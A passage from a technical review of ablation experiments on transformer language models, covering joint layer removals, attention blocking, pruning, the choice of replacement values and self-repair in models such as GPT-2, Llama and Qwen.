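| 10, 11, 12 | 3.61 | 19.79 | 0.18 |
| 13, 14, 15 | 1.23 | 8.00 | 0.15 |
| 7, 11, 15 | 16.49 | 16.32 | 1.01 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 15.81 | 15.27 | 1.03 |
| 10, 11 | 6.70 | 14.13 | 0.47 |
| 9, 11 | 16.56 | 14.49 | 1.14 |

Removing the second passes of layers 7, 8 and 9 together raised the loss less than removing that of layer 8 alone, which raised it by 9.07 millinats. Removing all twelve second passes raised the loss by 13.38 millinats, while removing only those of layers 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 raised it by 23.83. The same thing happened within layers, where removing all the second-pass expert outputs raised the loss by 38.23 millinats, but removing the second-pass attention outputs as well raised it by only 13.38.

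Removing a second pass from Accordion removes only a repetition of a layer, whereas removing a layer from GPT-2 Medium removes everything the layer does. Accordion's training also varied how many layers had second passes, using the first 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of the twelve, so removing the last three second passes leaves a configuration it was trained in. But it was never trained without the second passes of layers 7, 8 and 9 and with the later ones kept, and that removal still did far less damage than the sum of the three separate removals.

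Neighbouring passes may be adjusted to each other. In the intact model, the second passes of layers 7, 8, 10 and 11 write partly in the opposite direction to the next layer's first pass, with cosines between −0.45 and −0.38. The cosines are about zero when the model runs without second passes. Zhang and colleagues caution that this alignment doesn't establish what happens after a removal. They also don't attribute the pattern to the distance between layers, since the adjacent and spaced sets contain different layers. Layers 9 and 10 are neighbours, yet removing both did 97% as much damage as the two separate removals added together.

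A simple approximation can account for both results. Training adjusts the strength of each contribution to keep the loss low, so a slight change in strength should cost almost nothing, and the cost should then grow roughly with the square of the change. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the changes that two removals make to the signals near the output, and let the matrix $H$ describe how steeply the loss rises in each direction. If the changes add, then

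$$C(A,B)\approx\tfrac12(d_A+d_B)^{\!\top}H(d_A+d_B)=C(A)+C(B)+d_A^{\!\top}Hd_B.$$

The last term, the interaction, is positive when the two removals disturb the signals in similar directions and negative when their disturbances partly cancel. If removing A alone and removing B alone each do 1 unit of damage, removing both could do anywhere from 0 to 4 units.

Accordion provides a partial check. Halving the second-pass contribution in any one of layers 7 to 12 did between 18% and 29% as much damage as removing it, and the square law predicts 25%. The law also predicts that strengthening a contribution by half does as much damage as halving it. That was roughly true in layer 9, but in layers 7 and 8 strengthening did about five times as much damage, so the approximation is crude.

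If damage grows even roughly with the square of the combined change that lesions make, ten equal lesions with unrelated effects would do ten times as much damage as one, and ten that push in the same direction would do a hundred times as much. This would help to explain why lesions spread over several layers can produce symptoms that no single lesion does.

In other models, the effect of spacing between the removed layers varies. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) found that removing every other layer was hard to beat and that removing consecutive layers was harmful, the reverse of the pattern in Accordion. *No Free Swap* reports that in Qwen3-8B, removing layers 15, 17 and 20 raised perplexity by 10.2%, while removing the more widely spaced layers 17, 21 and 26 raised it by 15.3%.

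### Blocking one route in several layers

Removing layers eliminates everything they do. A more selective joint lesion blocks attention between chosen tokens in several consecutive layers and leaves the rest of those layers working. Blocking several layers is useful because information blocked in one layer may still pass between those tokens in the next. Geva and colleagues used this method in 2023 to trace how language models recall facts.

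*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, November 2026) applied the method to Laya, a model with 421 million weights that chooses among listed options and doesn't generate text. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token from which the model computes the option's score. When Khan and colleagues moved every name to another option's description, their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name and chose an option with the wrong description on 66.9% of 320 questions.

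They prevented each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of the model's 28. They set the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into an attention weight of zero. The model then followed the misleading name on only 16.2% of questions. With the names in their original places, its accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options had little effect.

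Blocking layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 points, the most of any single layer, compared with 50.7 points for blocking all four layers in the window. Khan and colleagues conclude that several layers read the name redundantly. Their results show that more than one layer contributes, but not that the layers duplicate one another. Blocking layer 17 alone lowered the rate by at least five points, so the effects could be additive only if layers 14 and 15 together contributed less than five points. Comparing the scores of the competing options after single and joint blocking would test redundancy better than counting choices.

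Ablating attention heads was much less selective. On the two types of question that Khan and colleagues had not used to choose components, the rate was 75.0% before any intervention. Ablating the 40 heads with the largest effects lowered the rate to 40.6% but also lowered accuracy with the original names from 90.3% to 74.7%. Blocking the route from name to marker in the four-layer window lowered the rate to 19.4%.

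Ablating all the heads in layer 16 did not lower the rate by even five points, although blocking attention to the name had a larger effect in that layer than in any other single layer. This is probably because the same layers also read the descriptions, which support the right answer. Blocking the route from the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the rate from 75.0% to 90.6%. Ablating every head in a layer removes both signals, and the effects can offset each other, so researchers can miss a function with a large lesion that they would find with a smaller, more selective one.

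The experiment used one model design and synthetic questions. Before running it, Khan and colleagues predicted that the model would read the names in the first third of its layers, but this prediction was wrong.

### Removing experts one after another

Joint lesions can also be limited to one layer. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed a token's active experts one after another, starting with the one the router weighted most heavily. The average loss rose most in the last layer, layer 15, but even there the loss on most tokens hardly changed. With seven of the eight experts removed, the median increase in loss was below 0.02 nats in every layer tested.

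Removing seven experts from layer 15 raised the loss by an average of 0.431 nats, and the worst-affected 5% of tokens contributed at least 0.13 nats of that. The loss on each of these tokens rose by at least 2.633 nats, which means that the probability of the correct next token fell to a fourteenth of its previous value or less. At the other layers, the smallest increase among the worst-affected 5% was no higher than 0.709 nats.

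Engmann and colleagues describe a "redundancy cliff" at layer 15. The averages don't show a sudden fall as more experts disappear:

| Experts removed from layer 15 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average added loss (nats) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.214 | 0.290 | 0.354 | 0.403 | 0.431 |

The first removal raises the loss by 0.082 nats and the last by only 0.028. If the experts had been full backups for one another, the early removals would have raised the loss little and the late ones much more. Individual tokens could still have thresholds at different points, which averaging would hide. The sharp differences are between layers and between tokens, so reporting only the median would suggest that the seven experts were dispensable, while reporting only the average would suggest that every token depended on them a little.

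### How many layers a model can lose

Engineers remove many layers at once to make models smaller and faster, and their results show how much they can remove before scores on standard tests drop. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed attention and feed-forward blocks separately, choosing the blocks that changed the direction of the residual stream least. They did not retrain the models.

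Removing attention lowered performance far less than removing feed-forward blocks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the intact Mistral-7B scored 83.2%. It scored 82.3% without attention in eight layers and 33.6% without feed-forward blocks in eight layers. This agrees with the greater effect of gate lesions in the 7B experiment by Roll and colleagues, although feed-forward blocks also contain more weights.

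Attention layers still have a limit. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

| Share of attention layers removed | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 78.7% |
| 38–40% | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 77.1% |
| 60–63% | 23.0% | 73.9% |

In the 8B model, removing attention from 12 of the 32 layers lowered the score by 1.6 points, and removing it from four more lowered the score by another 25.7. An experiment that stopped at 12 layers would not have shown this collapse. Removing attention from half of the 70B model's 80 layers lowered its score only slightly.

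However, larger models don't always tolerate joint lesions better. When He and colleagues removed 4 of Llama-2-13B's 40 layers whole, MMLU accuracy fell from 55.1% to 54.8%. Removing 4 of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers, a smaller share, lowered it from 68.5% to 60.2%, and removing 8 lowered it to 55.1%. The method for selecting layers may have worked less well on the larger model, in which case robustness depends on which layers are removed as well as on model size.

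In a later study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, the same group (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing half of the attention layers from LLaMA-3-70B lowered performance by 1.8%. They also found redundancy among attention layers in randomly initialised models, so training can't be its only cause. They attribute the redundancy partly to attention outputs being small relative to the residual stream. If that is right, many attention layers are dispensable because they contribute little, rather than because other layers duplicate what they do.

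The largest models in these many-layer removals have 70 billion weights. Han and colleagues ablated sets of neurons in models of up to 123 billion weights, and Salomone and colleagues removed families of experts from a model of 218 billion. Both studies removed several components together but left every layer in place, so they don't show how many layers a model of that size can lose.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

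Most of the tests above ask a model to choose an answer from a list. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared this with writing the answer, using questions that the intact models could answer both ways. After pruning, the models often could not write an answer that they could still pick from the options. Failing to write an answer therefore didn't mean that they had lost all the information supporting it.

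A lesion can make a model write the wrong answer but still pass a multiple-choice test, because a written answer has to outscore every other word in the vocabulary, while a multiple-choice answer only has to outscore the other options. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 5, the best wrong option has 2 and some unlisted word has 4.5. A lesion that lowers the right answer's logit to 4 leaves it ahead on the multiple-choice test, but the model now writes the unlisted word.

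Errors can also spread as a model generates text. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found that the residual stream and the logits were largely robust to pruning, but softmax amplified the remaining deviations, which then persisted from token to token during generation. Probabilities over a fixed set of answer options were more stable. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even very few layers could destroy the benefit models get from longer reasoning, while their results on knowledge tests remained stable. The damaged models repeated themselves, and they reconsidered their work less often.

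Accumulating errors are only part of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues gave models problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and scored only the first token of the answer, so no mistake could carry over from an earlier generated token. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still caused a substantial loss of accuracy.

This result shows that at least part of the damage affects arithmetic directly. The single-layer experiments of Nepal and colleagues had left open the possibility that long solutions magnified a mild general impairment. The critical layers may not be specialised for arithmetic, however. Removing layer 23 of Qwen, which Nepal and colleagues had found critical for mathematics, also made the model write far more code with unmatched brackets. Tracking brackets and doing arithmetic may depend on a shared process, or the layer may contain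 separate parts for each.

Removing more layers causes larger losses. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models in three families, average accuracy on the one-digit problems fell to 29%. They then retrained the damaged models on answers written by the intact ones. A Llama model recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tests that required generating text.

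Even retraining all the remaining weights on GSM8K problems didn't restore the original scores on that test:

| Model | Intact | A quarter of layers removed | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Retraining changes what the remaining layers do, so the last column doesn't measure the effect of the lesion alone. It does show that the models had lost more than the ability to format an answer, which retraining should easily restore. Shrestha and colleagues don't conclude that recovery is impossible, and they found that removing only a few layers preserved much of the ability to generate answers.

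### Removing layers and swapping them

Researchers sometimes call two layers redundant because the model still works after the layers are swapped. *No Free Swap* shows that swapping layers and removing them can lead to different conclusions about redundancy. It compares *interchange*, which swaps the weights of two layers, with *replacement*, which overwrites one layer's weights with a copy of the other's. It measures the effect of both by the KL divergence from the intact model's output.

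Suppose layers *i* and *j* receive the stream $x$ and add $g_i$ and $g_j$ to it, and neither contribution depends on the other. The operations then give:

| Operation | Stream after both positions |
|---|---|
| None | $x+g_i+g_j$ |
| Interchange *i* and *j* | $x+g_j+g_i$ |
| Remove *i* | $x+g_j$ |
| Replace *i* with a copy of *j* | $x+2g_j$ |

Swapping two layers can leave a model's output unchanged even if the model fails without one of them. The swap tests whether the order of the layers matters, not whether the model needs both. Similarly, replacing one layer's contribution with the other's does no harm if the two are alike, but the model may need both, in which case removing one would still do damage. Consistent with this distinction, Lad and colleagues found that swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

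*No Free Swap* nevertheless tried using both tests to choose which layers to remove, reasoning that layers whose order doesn't matter depend less on each other's output. The table shows how much perplexity rose when layers were removed according to each test.

| Basis for selection | Qwen3-8B, 3 layers | Qwen3-8B, 5 layers | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 layers | Llama-3.1-8B, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 10.2% | 45.4% | 40.3% | 85.0% |
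| Replacement | 48.1% | 116.5% | 39.1% | 84.7% |

In Qwen, interchange was a much better guide than replacement to which layers could be removed. The table shows the more successful of two ways of using interchange, but the other, which spread the removals out, also beat replacement, at 15.3% and 55.1%. In Llama the two tests were about equally good, but when three layers were removed, both did only slightly better than choosing layers at random, which raised perplexity by 40.4%. A low score on a swapping test is therefore not enough to show that a layer is dispensable.

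Another method, SLEB, tests removals on sample text and repeats the tests as it removes layers. This makes sense because a layer that the intact model can do without may be needed once others are gone. In Llama, removing three layers chosen by SLEB raised perplexity by 28.3%, and removing five raised it by 57.2%.

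## How the value put in place of a component changes the result

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, because the next operation needs a number from every component. Later components process the replacement like any other input. The measured effect of a lesion therefore combines the loss of the original signal with the effect of its replacement.

### Four replacements in one example

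Let $A(x)$ be a component's output on prompt $x$, and let $X'$ be another prompt drawn at random from the same set. The usual replacements are:

| Method | Value inserted |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ |
| Resample ablation | $A(X')$ |
| Optimal ablation | $a^*=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(X)\parallel M(X,a)\big)$ |

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They fix a component's output at a constant $a$, which starts at the mean and is adjusted step by step until the ablated model's next-token probabilities, $M(X,a)$, are as close as possible to the intact model's, $M(X)$. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains the constants in the same way for up to 1,000 steps.

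Suppose a component writes a value $a$, which is 5 when the subject is plural and 1 when it is singular, and the model has no other source of this information. Three quarters of the prompts have plural subjects. The margin of "are" over "is" is $2(a-3)$, so the intact model has a margin of +4 for plural subjects and −4 for singular ones, and always answers correctly.

| Method | Value inserted | Margin | Right answers | Average squared change in signal | Average KL divergence (nats) |
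|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | 25% | 19 | 4.36 |
| Resample | 5 or 1 | 4 or −4 | 62.5% | 6 | 1.45 |
| Mean | 4 | 2 | 75% | 3 | 0.55 |
| Optimal | 3.53 | 1.05 | 75% | 3.2 | 0.48 |

All four methods remove the same information, because none of the inserted values depends on the prompt's own subject. Yet zero ablation appears nine times as harmful as optimal ablation. Zero lies below the value for singular subjects, so it acts as an exaggerated singular signal. Resampling inserts the wrong signal at full strength in 37.5% of cases. With the optimal constant, the model gives "are" a probability of 74%, which is the intact model's average over all the prompts.

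If the component's output has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change in the signal is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ for zero ablation, $2\sigma^2$ for resampling and $\sigma^2$ for mean ablation. Zero and mean ablation should therefore give similar results when $\mu$ is near zero, while resampling disturbs the signal more. Mean ablation always changes the signal least, but it doesn't necessarily change the predictions least. Li and Janson note that it would if everything after the component were linear and the loss were a squared error.

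Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared replacements for individual entries of the attention heads' outputs, most of which vary around zero, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. When they replaced a random half of these entries in Mistral 7B, loss rose from 1.89 nats to 2.43 with means, 2.49 with zeros, and between 4.52 and 5.88 with resampled values. This ordering fits the formula. However, the resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which probably made them more disruptive than values from ordinary prompts. Each entry's most common value raised loss slightly less than the mean did, to 2.35 nats, but no method was best in every test. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zeros preserved more accuracy than the most common values when 90% of the entries were replaced.

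### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson call the two sources of harm *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion removes information that the model would have used, while spoofing inserts information that is wrong for the prompt. They illustrate the difference with a model that must tell two inputs apart and normally gives its answer a probability of 1. If the inputs are equally likely and the model loses the information that distinguishes them, it should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If it receives the signal for the other input, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

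Spoofing can also give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Critics of ablation argue that the resulting failure may reveal little about the component's normal function. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) developed this objection for experiments that remove words from a model's input. It imagines a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, an experimenter replaces it with a mask token. Because the classifier never saw that token in training, the measured importance depends partly on accidents such as the random starting weights.

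Hase and colleagues also measured how much the replacement matters. When they removed words at random from film reviews, replacing them with zero vectors lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did. In a separate test on sentence pairs, they trained the classifiers on both complete and incomplete inputs. This raised accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between replacements.

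The equivalent remedy for internal components is to train the network with dropout. Li and Janson accept that zero would then be a fair replacement, but point out that this training produces a different model. Dropout also encourages components to duplicate one another, which makes functions harder to localise. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) instead favours resampling for networks trained without layer dropout, because resampling inserts only values that the component naturally produces.

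Replacing a component's value with one that occurs naturally can still put the network in a state that does not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with two neurons whose joint activity always stays within a circle of radius $r$ centred on the origin. The states $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ both lie on the circle. If the network is in the first state and the second neuron's value is replaced with its value from the second state, the result is $(r,r)$, which lies outside the circle, $\sqrt2\,r$ from the origin. Grant and colleagues also found that three widely used interventions moved the activity of real networks away from its natural distribution.

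Li and Janson reply that almost any internal intervention puts the network in an unusual state, because each neuron's value is nearly determined by the values of the others in its layer. An unusual state is harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to a normal one. Grant and colleagues likewise distinguish harmless departures from those that activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and add that the same departure can be harmless for one claim and damaging for another. For example, a change that never reaches the output doesn't matter if an experimenter wants to know only whether the model can still answer, but it does matter if the claim is about the layers in between.

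The choice of prompts also determines what an ablation removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the reference prompts. In the example with "are" and "is", if every reference prompt had a plural subject, the mean would be 5 and mean ablation would not change the model's answers to plural prompts. Removing only the information that varies is useful for studying one distinction while leaving general grammatical processing intact, but it can hide a component that contributes the same amount on every prompt.

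### How far measured importance shrinks

Li and Janson ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time as the model completed sentences about Mary and John. One method they used was *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces a component's value with its value on a prompt that has the same wording but different names.

| Method | Average KL divergence (nats) | Optimal result as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
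|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation must give the lowest figure among methods whose replacement value does not depend on the prompt, because it minimises the quantity in the table, so the finding is the size of the gap. For a typical component, about nine tenths of the harm from zero ablation came from inserting zero instead of a better constant. The ranking of components also changed, so a researcher using zeros could select different heads for further study.

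The gap persists when much more of the model is ablated. Li and Janson searched for small circuits that could perform the task with everything else ablated. When they kept about 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also had to keep more components when it replaced the rest with zeros than when it used mean values.

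The replacement value can also affect how localised a function appears. In GPT-2-XL, Li and Janson disrupted the subject of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the intact outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. When they disrupted the subject with random noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. When they replaced the subject with an optimal constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, so the function appeared to be concentrated in fewer layers.

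Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant used in optimal ablation may activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't normally use for the task. A low score therefore shows only that the model could manage without the component's information, not that it normally does. The best constant also depends on which other components are ablated, so testing layers in pairs would require new constants for every pair. If an experimenter reused the constants from single ablations, some of the measured interaction could arise because those constants no longer suited the damaged model.

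The replacement mattered much less in a more recent comparison. Li and Subramani repeated their 2026 experiments on sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, using means instead of zeros. The accuracy losses under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97, and the average necessity of the sets rose from 0.56 to 0.59 with one selection method and from 0.11 to 0.14 with the other. Agreement was lower for sets of individual neurons, at 0.86 and 0.80.

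These results are compatible with those of Li and Janson. Accuracy is less sensitive than KL divergence, and Li and Subramani compared each targeted lesion with a random one that used the same replacement, so some of the misinformation probably cancelled out. Li and Subramani also didn't test optimal ablation. Zero and mean ablation can give similar results while both overstate a component's importance, and in GPT-2 small their average effects were much closer to each other than to that of optimal ablation. But Li and Janson's percentages come from one small model and one narrow task, so they can't be used as a general correction factor.

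### Replacing weights

Zero is also a choice of replacement value when weights are ablated. Roll and colleagues tested alternatives to it in Gemma 3 1B by damaging the key, gate, up and down matrices in four layers at 75% and 100% severity. They replaced the selected weights with zero or with the mean of the whole matrix, the weight's row or its column. The table compares the results for each mean with those for zero.

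| Replacement | Size relative to the weights removed | Median difference in KL divergence | Correlation of KL divergences | Similarity of the key versus feed-forward contrast (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix mean | 0.2% | 2% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Row mean | 2.5% | 17% | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Column mean | 4.9% | 55% | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Replacing weights with the matrix mean gave results close to those from zeroing them. With row or column means, the order of the lesions by damage was broadly similar to the order under zeroing, but the contrast between key and feed-forward lesions in the generated text was much less similar. The check used simple features of the text and no symptom scorer, so it doesn't show whether the symptom profiles in the main sweep would hold with a different replacement value.

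The close match for the matrix mean is expected, because positive and negative weights almost cancel. Their mean is so close to zero that the two lesions are nearly the same. A component's average output, however, can be far from zero. Suppose a unit has weights of 1 and −1 and its inputs are usually about 5 and 1, so its output is usually about 4. Replacing both weights with their mean, 0, gives an output of 0, whereas mean ablation of the output would insert about 4. The check by Roll and colleagues therefore supports using zero in place of the average weight, but it can't show whether later layers would have worked better with the component's average output.

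Random re-initialisation, which replaces trained weights with new random ones, is a different kind of damage. The earlier experiments on aphasia in OLMoE used it to lesion experts. For a single output with inputs $x_i$ and independent new weights of mean zero and variance $\tau^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y]=0,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[\tilde y]=\tau^2\sum_i x_i^2.$$

Unlike a fully zeroed matrix, a fully re-initialised one still produces signals that vary with the input, but later layers weren't trained to use them. The harm can therefore include misinformation even at 100% severity. It also depends on the scale of the new weights and on the random draw. Roll and colleagues didn't include this method in their comparison.

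### Matching the replacement to the question

Zero ablation suits questions about physical removal. An engineer who deletes a layer to make a model faster needs to know how the model performs when that layer adds nothing, including any harm from the unfamiliar state this creates. Zeroing weights is also reasonable for studying how a network fails under damage, provided that researchers don't treat the symptoms as direct evidence of the component's normal function. Re-initialisation suits the narrower question of what happens when a component loses its training but remains active.

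Optimal ablation is the best of these methods for measuring how much a task depends on the information a component carries, but it requires training. Mean ablation approximates it with less computation. Resampling tests a stricter claim, that exchanging a component's signal between prompts makes no difference. Counterfactual ablation is the most precise way to study a single distinction, such as which name appeared first, but it needs prompts that match token by token. In Li and Janson's example, "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city", the word "not" shifts every later token, so the replacement would come from the wrong word.

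The percentage of components damaged therefore doesn't fully describe severity. In the Mistral experiment, replacing half of the attention entries raised loss by 0.60 nats with zeros and by at least 2.63 with resampled values, over four times as much. The damage done by a single method also varies with the prompt, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by placing zero, mean and resample ablation on one scale. Researchers also differ in where they insert zeros. Li and Janson left the padding token at the start of each prompt untouched, because heads may attend to it when no other token gives a strong signal, while other researchers zero a head's output at every position. Two studies that both report zeroing 10% of a model's heads may thus have disrupted it to different degrees, and a measure such as the KL divergence from the intact model would reveal the difference.

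## How the remaining components respond to a removal

After an ablation, the outputs of later components can change in ways that offset part of the loss, which makes the removed component look less important than it was. Researchers found this compensation, also called self-repair, in GPT-2 small in 2022 and still disagree about its cause.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In the task with Mary and John, the model has to complete a sentence with the one of two names that has appeared only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Two others, the negative name movers, attend to the same name but lower its logit. The intact model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, with an average difference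 of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, compared with 11% in the later experiment by Gong and colleagues. Wang and colleagues then searched the damaged model for heads that wrote directly to the output and found others that now copied the name. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

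In the intact model, four of the eight backups closely resembled name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. One of the other two mainly copied the wrong name, and the last seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

Compensation occurs even in models trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might explain it, because dropout trains a model to work when parts are missing.

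### Direct and total effects

Measuring compensation requires two quantities. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a token's logit while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect also includes the responses of later components, and this is what an ordinary ablation measures. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define compensation as the difference between the two changes:

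$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later components have then compensated for the other 0.3. If the logit had instead fallen by 0.8, changes in later components would have lowered it by a further 0.3, and the compensation would be −0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two effects in a 32-layer model with seven billion weights from the company's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated the attention or feed-forward block of one layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

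In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In the paper's examples, attention layer 20, which comes a little after the ablated layer, contributed more after the ablation, while most other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The model was trained without any form of dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation, although it might still contribute in GPT-2.

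Late feed-forward blocks responded differently. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the model's own preferred token, and they lowered it less after an attention layer that supported that token was ablated. For ablations at the middle layers, this response and the increase in later attention together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relative contributions of the two changed with the depth of the ablated layer. When *The Hydra Effect* ablated attention in layer 23, almost all the compensation came from feed-forward blocks, and the compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the later changes.

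### Compensation in ordinary text

Both experiments used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda tested whether models from several families also compensate for the removal of individual heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the results over a million tokens of the model's training data. They also examined the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, to focus on cases where the head mattered.

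Compensation was common in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head that had supported the correct token sometimes improved the model's prediction of that token. For one Pythia-410M head with a substantial direct effect, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. The 70% average restoration in the Chinchilla model therefore doesn't mean that a typical ablation understates every contribution by 70%.

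Part of the compensation came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its logits. The model divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the factor falls to $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it except normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

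$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 12 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.27, because the 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the 0.5 loss. If the ratio is 1.05, removing the head raises the logit by 0.075, even though the head had supported the right token.

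For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The replacement value can therefore create compensation as well as change the apparent damage. Normalisation restored about 30% of the direct effect, averaged over heads in many layers. Rushing and Nanda present this as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values at 0% and 100%. Their summary also gives 30% as a possible share of the compensation, which is a different quantity. If the model makes up only half of the lost effect, restoring 30% of that effect accounts for 60% of the compensation.

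Another part came from a few neurons in the last feed-forward block that normally lowered the right token's logit and lowered it less after the head was removed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each block, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensated most on different prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in ways that largely cancelled out, so the few strongest neurons do not account for the block's whole response.

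### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose one explanation, that some later components already oppose a signal in the intact model and ablating its source merely reduces that opposition. Removing the signal completely can't test this because it shows only the states before and after, so they changed the signal in steps.

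Researchers asked four models, each with seven to nine billion weights, whether statements were true or false. They paired each statement with another that differed in a single fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. The verdict margin was the average logit across spellings of the right answer minus the average across spellings of the wrong one.

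A very small core of neurons had a large effect on the verdict. The table shows the sum of the margins on true and false statements, before and after each core neuron's activation was replaced with its activation on the partner statement.

| Model | Neurons in the core | Intact margin | Margin with the core inverted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
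| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a core of one or two neurons carries 53% to 57% of the verdict. But they inverted the core's signal, which does more damage than removing it. If the effects add, removing the signal would reduce the margin by half as much, or 26% to 28%. The average verdict also stayed correct after the inversion, so other components supplied enough information to decide it.

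The dose places every possible replacement on one scale. It is +1 when a core neuron has its normal activation, 0 when its activation is halfway between the values for the two statements, and −1 when it has the partner's value. If *m* is the halfway value and Δ is the partner's activation minus the normal one, inserting the value *v* gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on one true statement and 2 on its false partner, and activations of 5 and 4 on another pair. The table gives the doses on the true statements.

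| Replacement | Value inserted | Dose, first pair | Dose, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
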